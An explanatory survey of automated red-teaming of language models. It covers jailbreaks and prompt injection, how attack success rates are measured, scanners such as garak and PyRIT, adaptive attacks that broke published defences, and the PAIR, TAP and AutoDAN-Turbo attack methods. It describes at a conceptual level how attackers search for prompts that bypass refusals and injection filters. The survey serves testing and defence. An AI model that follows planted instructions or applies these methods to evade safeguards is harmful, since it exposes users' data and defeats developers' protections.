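# Automated adversarial testing of AI systems, from fixed attack lists to research agents

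## What is automated adversarial testing, and what does its score measure?

Automated adversarial testing is the use of software to attack an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before someone hostile does. Practitioners mostly call adversarial testing red-teaming, a term from computer security, where a hired "red team" plays the intruder. People can do it by hand, sending messages and noting which ones get through. But *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that skilled testers are slow and expensive. The work also has to be repeated whenever the developer rebuilds the system. For these reasons, researchers have automated more and more of it.

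The systems under attack are large language models, which are programs that take a written input (the prompt) and produce a written reply. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, then train them further to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. Many models now also work as agents, which means they can use tools to read web pages, run code and send email, so a mistake can do damage directly.

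A test has three parts: an attacker, a target and a judge. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a pipeline. The attacker produces a prompt, and the target, which is the model or application under test, produces a response. The judge then scores the response 1 for success, which always means the attacker's success, or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a few lines of code that look for words of refusal.

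Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a current example in its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1. The attacker is a language model without the usual training to refuse, and it plays a human red-teamer who wants help with a cyberattack. It can call the target up to 400 times. It learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach. The test runs in an isolated environment with a concrete goal, and a program checks whether the attacker reached that goal.

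### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most attacks in this literature are either jailbreaks or prompt injections, which differ in who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by trying to get the model to do something the developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse a plain request but comply when the user presents it as a scene from a novel.

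In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by planting instructions in text the model reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user never sees this instruction, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Anthropic notes in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 that one such instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the outsider doesn't have to choose a specific victim.

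*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two attacks also differ in whom they harm. Jailbreaks usually concern material that could hurt the public, while prompt injections hurt a particular user, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files. This matters for judges, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email, but deciding whether a reply gives real help with something forbidden often takes interpretation.

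### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. The attacker can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into two settings. In the more permissive one, the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. In the stricter one, the attacker sees only the finished text.

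Access only partly limits the choice of method, because an attacker can develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on one whose weights are secret. Nasr and colleagues also grant the attacker plenty of computing power under every kind of access, because they want to test whether a defence holds at all, and a defence could otherwise pass just because the tester ran out of computing power.

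### The loop

Nearly all automated methods run some version of the same loop. Nasr and colleagues, who used it against twelve published defences, call it the "PSSU" loop, for propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, tries and scores each one, and selects the more promising. It then updates whatever it uses to make the next batch, and repeats.

The steps differ between families of methods. A gradient-based attacker proposes swaps of single tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. It scores each swap by how probable it makes the unwanted reply, and carries the best ones into the next round. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is itself a language model, the score is its reward, and the update changes its weights so that it tends to produce more of what worked. An evolutionary search updates a pool of stored candidates and creates the next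 variants from them, leaving the attacking model's weights unchanged. Human testers also follow these steps when they write an attack, observe the result, keep what seemed to help and rethink their approach.

The score used inside the loop can differ from the judge's verdict. Almost every candidate fails early in a search, and if they all score zero, the attacker can't tell which ones to build on. A graded score helps by distinguishing near misses from other failures. For example, when Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that screen for injected instructions, they fed the filter's confidence back to the attacker so it could tell when a failed attempt had come close.

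Some common tests omit part of the loop. A fixed list of attacks involves no search. Sending a model the same request a hundred times and keeping the worst reply adds selection, but later attempts don't use the results of earlier ones.

### Strings, prompts, strategies, programs

The loop doesn't specify what a candidate is. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) sorts automated methods by their search space, the set of things the search may change.

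At the lowest level, the search changes a string of tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a short suffix to add to a request, and the suffix need not make sense to a human reader. At the next level, the search changes a prompt in ordinary language. In a method called PAIR, an attacking model reads the target's reply, rewrites the prompt and tries again. At the level above that, the search is over strategies, which are written descriptions of an approach. AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies in a library, which an attacking model uses to write its prompts.

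Gautam and colleagues observe that in all of these methods, the researchers wrote the surrounding program once and did not change it. In their own system, AUTORISE, a coding agent revises that program by editing the file that determines how to generate prompts, which techniques to combine and which target to send them to. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, does the scoring. One change to the attack program can alter every later attack, rather than the single attack that a token change alters.

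The search space is separate from the search method. For example, Gautam and colleagues classify an evolutionary method that evolves suffixes as token-level, and another that evolves readable prompts as prompt-level.

The levels appeared in roughly this order, but the older kinds remain in use. In October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreak methods, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), PAIR and a genetic algorithm from the same year as GCG. The search space is therefore a better way to organise the history than dates.

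### What the success rate counts

Testers usually report an attack success rate, a term that covers at least two quantities. Srivastava and colleagues define it as the share of inputs that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies actually report the share of goals achieved, where a goal is one forbidden request on the test list. The attacker may have had one try at each goal or several hundred.

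The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the per-case rate is the share of cases with at least one success. In a test with 50 cases and 100 attempts at each, the per-attempt rate divides the number of successes by 5,000, and the per-case rate divides the number of cases with at least one success by 50. Anthropic publishes both rates for Claude, and they can move in opposite directions. In a test of prompt injection in coding tasks, a filter for injected instructions lowered the per-attempt rate against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences that small may well be noise, but a reader who saw only one rate would not know that the other had moved in the opposite direction.

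The per-case rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, even if the target's robustness stays the same. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. At p = 1%, this chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 98% at 392.

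The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. The researchers who published it reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, against the same Llama 2 model. They drew 392 responses to each request with their own method and counted the request as broken if the highest-scoring response passed the judge. With Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they drew only one response from the finished prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old.

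Sending the same request many times can produce a score that seems to come from a sophisticated attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to a small Llama 2 model. With one reply to each request, none of their judges counted a success. With 100 replies to each, a language model acting as judge counted half of the requests as successful attacks, and a crude check for words of refusal counted all of them. Any method that reports its best result out of many tries should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

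### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every case is equally hard and that attempts are independent. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 show how far off this can be. In tests where the model operated a computer's graphical interface, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If the formula held, the attacker would have a 1 − 0.9946^200, or about 66%, chance of breaking each scenario, and would break about nine of the 14. Instead, all of its roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario.

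An average doesn't show this kind of concentration. If 100 cases have an average success chance of 1% per attempt and are all equally hard, about 63 of them will be broken at least once within 100 attempts each. If one case is broken on every attempt and the other 99 never are, the average is still 1%, but only one case is broken. For any given average, the per-case rate is highest when all cases are equally hard, as long as the attempts at each case are independent.

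Feng and colleagues give each case its own success chance, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). They derive that, for large N, the share of cases still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many cases have a success chance very close to zero. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 2.5, which is far slower than the simple formula predicts. With 100 attempts per case, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

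Because α differs between methods, their ranking can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another method, ADV-LLM, on a single attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A claim that one attack is stronger than another is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

Attempts may also not be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth (2026)* describes an experiment in which the method produced only one distinct prompt per request, and the target ran with its randomness switched off. The hundred attempts were therefore nearly the same attempt repeated, apart from small differences caused by how the server grouped its work. The paper recommends checking for this by counting how many different responses came back.

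When an attacker learns, the dependence is in the opposite direction, because its later attempts should be better than its first. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li test an attacker that reads the target's earlier replies and changes its approach between rounds. The attacker's opening move alone succeeds 0–1% of the time. Putting that figure into the formula would therefore be a poor guide to what the attacker can do with more rounds.

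### Finding failures and measuring robustness

How much any of this matters depends on what the test is for. Some testers want to find failures so that someone can fix them, which is the reason Anthropic gives for testing Fable 5.1 so extensively. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof". For this purpose, one confirmed failure that the developer can reproduce is enough, and the number of attempts it took makes little difference.

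Other testers want to estimate how robust a system is, often to compare it with another system or with last year's version. Chouldechova and colleagues ask these testers to state what counts as a failure, what population of goals the test list represents, and what knowledge and resources the attacker may use. The list itself can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in one well-known set of supposedly forbidden requests. They found that answering one would clearly violate the developer's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high attack success rate on those ten is very weak evidence about a system's safety.

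A method can be good at finding weaknesses but poor at measuring how vulnerable a system is, or the reverse. An attacker that finds one weakness and keeps exploiting it may give the developer a very useful result, but its success rate reflects only that weakness, not the system as a whole. Putting a fixed set of requests to each new version in the same way allows a fair comparison between versions, but it may never reveal a new weakness.

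Even a careful estimate holds only for the attacker used to produce it. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence robust; it can only show that a strong attempt to break it failed. A strong test can also overstate the everyday danger. Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker "deliberately permissive", because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many tries at each. Most real attackers can't see the system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

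## What can a fixed list of attacks tell you?

In the simplest automated test, somebody writes a list of attacks in advance, a program sends them to the target, and a second program checks the replies. The test is static because the list stays the same whatever the target does. Software that runs such tests is often called a scanner, after the tools that check computer networks for known weaknesses.

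### How garak scans a model

A widely used scanner is garak, a free tool that NVIDIA maintains. Version 0.18.0, the current one in late 2026, has more than 190 probes, which are small programs that each try to cause one kind of failure, such as leaking private data or complying with a well-known jailbreak. A probe sends its prompts to the target and collects several replies to each (five by default), because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A detector then checks each reply for the failure and scores it. By default, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, or successful attack.

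The detectors are fairly crude. According to garak's *FAQ*, most of them either use a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or look for keywords. For example, one jailbreak asks the model to put a certain marker in its answer, and the matching detector looks for that marker. If the model does what the attacker wanted but leaves out the marker, the detector records a pass. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the developers measure such errors by running detectors on replies with known labels, though they haven't yet done this for every detector. *Garak*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises users to check hits by hand before acting on them.

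After a run, garak produces a summary, a list of hits and a full log of every prompt, reply and score. The headline figure is the per-attempt rate, the share of all replies that were hits. garak's *Reporting* adds hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a hit, averaged over prompts. If a prompt received n replies and c of them were hits, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One hit in five replies gives 20% for k = 1, 40% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 5. With the default of five replies, hit@k can't be calculated beyond k = 5, but a determined attacker may try hundreds of times.

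Scores from different probes aren't comparable, because some probes are much harder to resist than others. The developers therefore run the same probes on a set of recent models and report how far the target scores above or below their average. As garak's *Calibration* points out, a target can do well on this measure and still fail often if the other models failed more often.

The tool also gives a single overall score from 1 to 5. For each pair of probe and detector, garak takes the worse of the absolute and relative grades, then combines the results across pairs using a harmonic mean, which gives low grades extra weight. Grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* tells users never to rely on this number in place of the full report.

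NVIDIA now says garak has static, dynamic and adaptive probes, so a garak run is a static test only if the user chooses static probes.

### PyRIT and scripted conversations

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) provides parts that testers use to build their own tests. Its *User Guide* lists them: collections of prompts, connections to targets, converters that turn a prompt into another form (such as an image or audio), scorers that judge replies, and a database that stores the conversations. PyRIT uses the term "attack" for a script that combines these parts.

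A single-turn attack sends one message and scores the reply. A multi-turn attack uses the score to decide what to send next, until it reaches its goal or runs out of turns. When Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, it described single-turn attacks as faster and multi-turn attacks as closer to how real adversaries behave, according to Security Affairs' *Microsoft released red teaming tool PyRIT for Generative AI*. Microsoft also said the tool doesn't replace manual red-teaming.

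PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*. The release removed older interfaces and changed how the tool stores results, so users have to convert earlier scripts and data. Microsoft (2025) has built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent, a testing service on its Foundry platform.

Multi-turn tests are less repeatable than a fixed list of attacks. Each new message depends on the target's previous reply, so two runs of the same script can become quite different conversations. PyRIT also often uses language models as judges, and their judgments can vary from run to run. A tester checking whether last week's update made a model worse may prefer the fixed list, even though it is less realistic.

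### HarmBench, a fixed list of requests

A test can also fix the forbidden requests and leave the method of attack open. The best-known early example is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). *HarmBench* found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers, and they overlapped so little that nobody could tell which attack was best. One neglected setting, the length of the reply given to the judge, could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge only checked for certain phrases.

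HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 110 of which involve images. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences under one protocol, which fixed the reply length at 512 tokens. No attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Researchers still use HarmBench as a common source of requests, though its 2024 rankings are out of date. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used its requests to test two defences against jailbreaks, and their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one and 100% against the other. The benchmark is saturated for those two defences, because a stronger attack could barely score higher.

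Contamination is harder to establish. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of the requests for testing and told researchers not to tune attacks or defences on them, but the requests are public and the rule depends on trust. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a model refuses these requests because it is generally cautious or because it was trained on them.

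The problem is more obvious with lists of finished attacks. Rubinlake notes that developers widely train against well-known jailbreaks, so a model that resists them may look more robust than it is. The same happened with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues observe that new defences quickly beat the benchmark's static attacks.

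### What lists do well

A fixed list is well suited to regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The tester sends the same prompts before and after the update and compares the results prompt by prompt. An early example in garak's documentation compares two OpenAI models using probes that disguise instructions in various text encodings. Only two of the encodings worked against the older model, but the newer one was much more vulnerable.

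Fixed lists are also cheap to run. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents garak as a first test for a team that wants to use hardware it already owns. Running every probe can take hours, but a small selection is enough for a routine check. The log contains every prompt and reply, so another person can later see exactly what the tester tried.

Comparisons across versions of a model are valid only if the test stays the same, but good scanners keep changing. "No garak score is stable over time," its developers write, and they intend this. The same target will most likely score worse on a later version of garak. They advise users to compare overall scores only between runs with the same version and settings, which users can check with a supplied checksum (a short code computed from the setup). UK Government BEIS's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide to a public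 collection of AI tests, describes a similar system, in which part of a test's version number changes whenever a revision could affect scores. Testers can also update a list and keep the comparison by running the older model again on the new version, though this requires extra testing.

Suppose a scanner sends 300 attacks and none succeeds. If 1% of attacks of this kind worked, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks work, assuming that the 300 are a random sample and that the detector misses nothing. But this conclusion covers only attacks like those on the list, and a real attacker can try others.

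### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one with methods adapted to it. They used four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variants, and a competition among human testers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. In the reinforcement learning runs, they also gave the attacking model the part of the defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.

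The table gives the automated results. For the four filters, the target behind the filter was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned on known attacks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
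| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters injected instructions | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters injected instructions | Search | 94% |
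| Model Armor | Filters injected instructions | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters injected instructions | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%; 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

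The most quoted contrast is for two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. But both figures depend on the model behind the defence. Each cell in the next table gives the static rate first and the adaptive rate second.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
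|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack still worked in 28% of cases. The GPT-5 Mini row is more troubling for anyone who relies on lists, because the static attack's success rate was zero even with no defence. Anyone could have added a useless defence and truthfully reported that no attack on the list got through.

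The search also had more tries, since it could query the target up to 800 times in each case, while the static attack was a single template. The gap between 95% and 1% therefore reflects the extra tries as well as adaptation. The study doesn't separate the two effects, so the rates don't show how much adaptation alone helps.

Jain and colleagues kept more conditions fixed, using the same 21 scenarios, attackers and scoring throughout. The success rate was 0–1% when they counted only the opening move, and between 8.3% and 19.0% when they counted all 15 rounds. Repetition may explain part of this increase too, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. But the attacks also bore little resemblance to those in existing benchmarks, so a list built from those benchmarks would probably not have included them.

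### Why practice on known attacks doesn't carry over

A static test scores a defence D by the average of s(a, D) over a fixed list of attacks L, where s(a, D) is 1 if attack a beats D and 0 otherwise. A determined attacker needs only one attack that works, so their success depends on the maximum of s(a, D) over every attack they could find, which can be 1 even when the average is close to zero.

The gap widens because the attacker acts after the developer. The developer knows the list and can adjust the defence until the average falls. The attacker then studies the finished defence and picks an attack to suit it. The title of Nasr and colleagues' paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, refers to this order.

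RPO shows how this happens. Its designers generated attacks and used them to tune a protective prompt. The prompt works if future attacks resemble those, but Nasr and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they will. Public collections of attacks are small, so a defence can fit their peculiarities. Attackers can also write anything they like, so new attacks will differ from old ones. In most areas of machine learning, partial success on unfamiliar cases is still useful, but an attacker will look for the cases where the defence fails and keep using them.

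Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like ordinary office messages, with no obvious attempt to override the user's instructions. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the successful attacks the search found. This suggests that a defence can learn to stop particular examples of a strategy but still fail against a version tailored to its weaknesses. Adding more examples to the list may therefore help a defence stop those examples but do little against new versions.

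Researchers had met the same problem with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels slightly. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against an attacker who adapted. Training worked better when each round included new attacks on the current model, though it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers should likewise evaluate language model defences by trying as hard as they can to break them. Surviving such an attempt is much better evidence that a defence works than a clean scan is.

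### The case for keeping the list

Because Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, their results don't show how hard each defence was to break. Many real attackers try once or twice with an attack they found online. A defence that stops these attackers has some value, and Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters.

This argument has limits. Among the search attacks that succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker can easily send that many messages. Producing them was expensive because the search used a leading model at its highest reasoning setting, but that expense tends to fall as models get cheaper.

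The study also doesn't rank the defences, because the tests differed from one to another. Someone choosing between two filters might get more use from a fixed list that tests both with the same attacks. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results weakly support this. PIGuard and MELON, the two defences that stopped every static attack, also had the lowest success rates for adaptive attacks, at 71% and 89%. But two other defences were at 90%, and on GPT-5 Mini the static test gave every defence the same score of zero. A list of attacks also can't show how a defence affects ordinary work. With PIGuard in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

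The better argument for lists is that a failure is informative, even though a pass is not. If an old attack starts working again after an update, the developer has found a real problem cheaply and can reproduce it immediately. An adaptive search costs more to find the same problem, and its results vary considerably between runs, so small changes are hard to detect. It makes sense to run a list after every update and save adaptive attacks for testing claims that a defence is robust.

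The successful attacks from an adaptive test can go on the list at its next update. But Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat these attacks as a target, because a defence tuned to stop them is again fitted to a fixed set.

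## How did language models come to write and revise the attacks?

Researchers first used language models to write a wider range of tests than people could put on a fixed list, and only later used them to adjust an attack based on the target's replies.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, the company's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher was also the attacker. Given a one-line instruction, it wrote questions that someone might ask at the start of a conversation. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained to recognise offensive text, flagged the chatbot's offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer. The comparison set from paid human testers contained 2,598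 questions in total.

About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's, presumably because the human testers were trying to provoke the chatbot. A developer can therefore learn more from Gopher's questions about what could happen to an ordinary user. The team could also test for a different problem by writing a new instruction, which usually took a few minutes. With such instructions, they found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own contact details.

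In the basic version, the attacker got no feedback on which questions had worked. Perez and colleagues tried several ways of adding it. When they put successful questions into the instruction as examples, the attacker drew offensive replies more often and its questions stayed about as varied. When they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, over 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

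### Showing the attacker the reply

All of these versions wrote each question in one go. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the attacker revises its prompt after reading the target's reply. The attacker is given a forbidden request and asked for a prompt that will get the target to comply. If the judge counts the attempt as a failure, the prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker, which writes an assessment of its progress and a new prompt. The attacker keeps the whole history, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

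On 100 forbidden requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna (a small open model), 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and never against Claude 2. Its successful attacks took an average of 10 to 56 queries, depending on the target. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search over strings of tokens, used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna. All these targets are now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The drop in queries mattered more because it made automated attacks practical against models that outsiders can reach only through a paid service.

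In PAIR, Chao and colleagues ran up to 30 separate conversations for each request, with at most three attempts in each, so the attacker could revise an attack only twice per conversation. Some of the success may therefore come from the many fresh starts, which would help even an attacker that learned nothing from the replies.

The choice of judge also affected the rates. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but it counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open model for classifying unsafe text, which made that mistake only 7% of the time but missed 47% of the replies that the experts counted as jailbreaks. PAIR's published rates are therefore probably too low, and the attacker must sometimes have kept revising a prompt that had already worked.

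*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's line of revisions into a branching tree. In its method, TAP, the attacker writes several variants of its current attempt. A second language model, the evaluator, discards the variants that look unlikely to work before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the highest-scoring attempts start the next round.

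Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries to the target, compared with 60% and 37.7 for PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues then tested TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with parts of the method removed. Without branching, when the attacker wrote only one variant at a time, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the number of queries to the target nearly doubled.

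### What a memory adds

PAIR and TAP start afresh with every request, so nothing the attacker learns carries over to the next. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a library of strategies as memory.

The library starts empty. The attacker works through 50 practice requests many times, and the program logs every prompt, reply and score. Another language model then compares pairs of attempts in which one scored higher and describes what changed. That description becomes a strategy, which Liu and colleagues define as any information that raises the score when the attacker adds it. The program files the strategy under the target's reply to the lower-scoring attempt. When a target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies that helped most in that situation and passes them to the attacker. If nothing on file has helped much, it instructs the attacker to avoid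 those strategies and try something else.

Across eight models, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench requests. The runner-up, an evolutionary method called Rainbow Teaming that uses eight strategies written by people, averaged 33.1%. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate ranged from 88.5% against GPT-4 Turbo to about 34% against the smallest Llama 2. In a separate comparison, its rate was 1.6% against Claude 2.1, a model on which almost nothing had worked, so its long memory was little help there.

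The library kept learning from the same HarmBench requests that Liu and colleagues used for the final test, but this overlap probably explains little of the lead. They gave the rival methods the same total number of attempts, and the success rate dropped by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

The library also worked on targets other than the one it came from, but the results depended a lot on which model used it. Liu and colleagues took 21 strategies learned against the smallest Llama 2 and used them, without further learning, against Llama 3 70B. The success rate was 41.3% with the small Llama 2 as the attacker and 58.8% with Llama 3 70B as the attacker. A strategy is only a description, which the attacker has to turn into a convincing prompt.

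People can also add strategies to the library. When Liu and colleagues added seven from academic papers, the attack success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automated this step by using an agent to read papers.

Their system has two agents. One searches a database of academic papers for recent attacks, rates them for novelty and reported performance, and writes code for the promising ones. It can also combine ideas from several papers into new attacks. It tries each new attack on a small set of HarmBench requests and revises any that succeeds less than 30% of the time. The other agent runs the tests, choosing from the attack library for each case based on how often each attack and combination has worked and how many queries it took. The system is still some way from inventing attack algorithms itself, since many of its ideas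 come from papers that people wrote.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 HarmBench requests. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of language model calls per request. The second column gives the number of calls a method needed beforehand to build its library.

| Method | Calls beforehand | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
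|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 60% / 26 | 53% / 27 | 81% / 25 | 4% / 25 |
| TAP | None | 60% / 762 | 66% / 683 | 88% / 632 | 5% / 723 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60,000 | 67% / 8 | 76% / 6 | 96% / 3 | 2% / 258 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 82% / 14 | 69% / 16 | 96% / 9 | 28% / 12 |
| One fixed jailbreak by a human expert | None | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% |

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues claim that AutoRedTeamer has a 20% higher success rate than existing approaches on Llama 3.1 70B and uses 46% less computation. The 46% matches the difference between PAIR's 26 calls per request and AutoRedTeamer's 14. AutoDAN-Turbo, whose success rate was closest to AutoRedTeamer's, needed only 8 calls per request on that model, but it had already used 60,000 calls to build its library. Spread over 240 requests, those calls add 250 to each request. AutoDAN-Turbo would have to attack about 10,000 requests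 before it used fewer calls in total than AutoRedTeamer.

AutoRedTeamer trailed AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o and tied with it on Mixtral. Its most impressive result was a 28% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the other automated methods almost always failed. Yet a single fixed prompt written by a human expert reached 14% on the same model, and Zhou and colleagues had included that prompt in AutoRedTeamer's initial library.

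Against Llama 3.1 70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only the four attacks that people had supplied, 78% with only the attacks that the paper-reading agent had added, and 82% with both. The agent's attacks evidently work, but adding them to the human-supplied ones raised the success rate by a modest seven points, and with 240 requests, chance could account for part of that gain.

AutoRedTeamer can also start with only the name of a risk. Zhou and colleagues gave it 314 categories from a published taxonomy, and it wrote its own test cases for each. These succeeded 90% of the time against the small Llama 3 model, compared with 21% for a fixed benchmark that people had written for the same categories. Most of that gap is to be expected, because AutoRedTeamer revised its prompts when they failed.

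The table also shows why success rates are hard to compare across papers. Mehrotra and colleagues report that PAIR and TAP succeeded against GPT-4o on 78% and 94% of requests. Zhou and colleagues got 53% and 66% for the same methods against a model of the same name. The two teams used different requests and different attacking models. They also counted model calls differently. TAP's count looks low when Mehrotra and colleagues include only messages to the target, and very high when Zhou and colleagues add the calls to the attacker and the evaluator. A tester worried about detection would care about messages to the target, while one paying for the computing would care about all the calls.

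### An agent that sets up the test

By 2026 there were dozens of published attack methods, and choosing and configuring them took considerable work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that does this work. All three authors work for Dreadnode, a security company, and the agent runs on Dreadnode's platform, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

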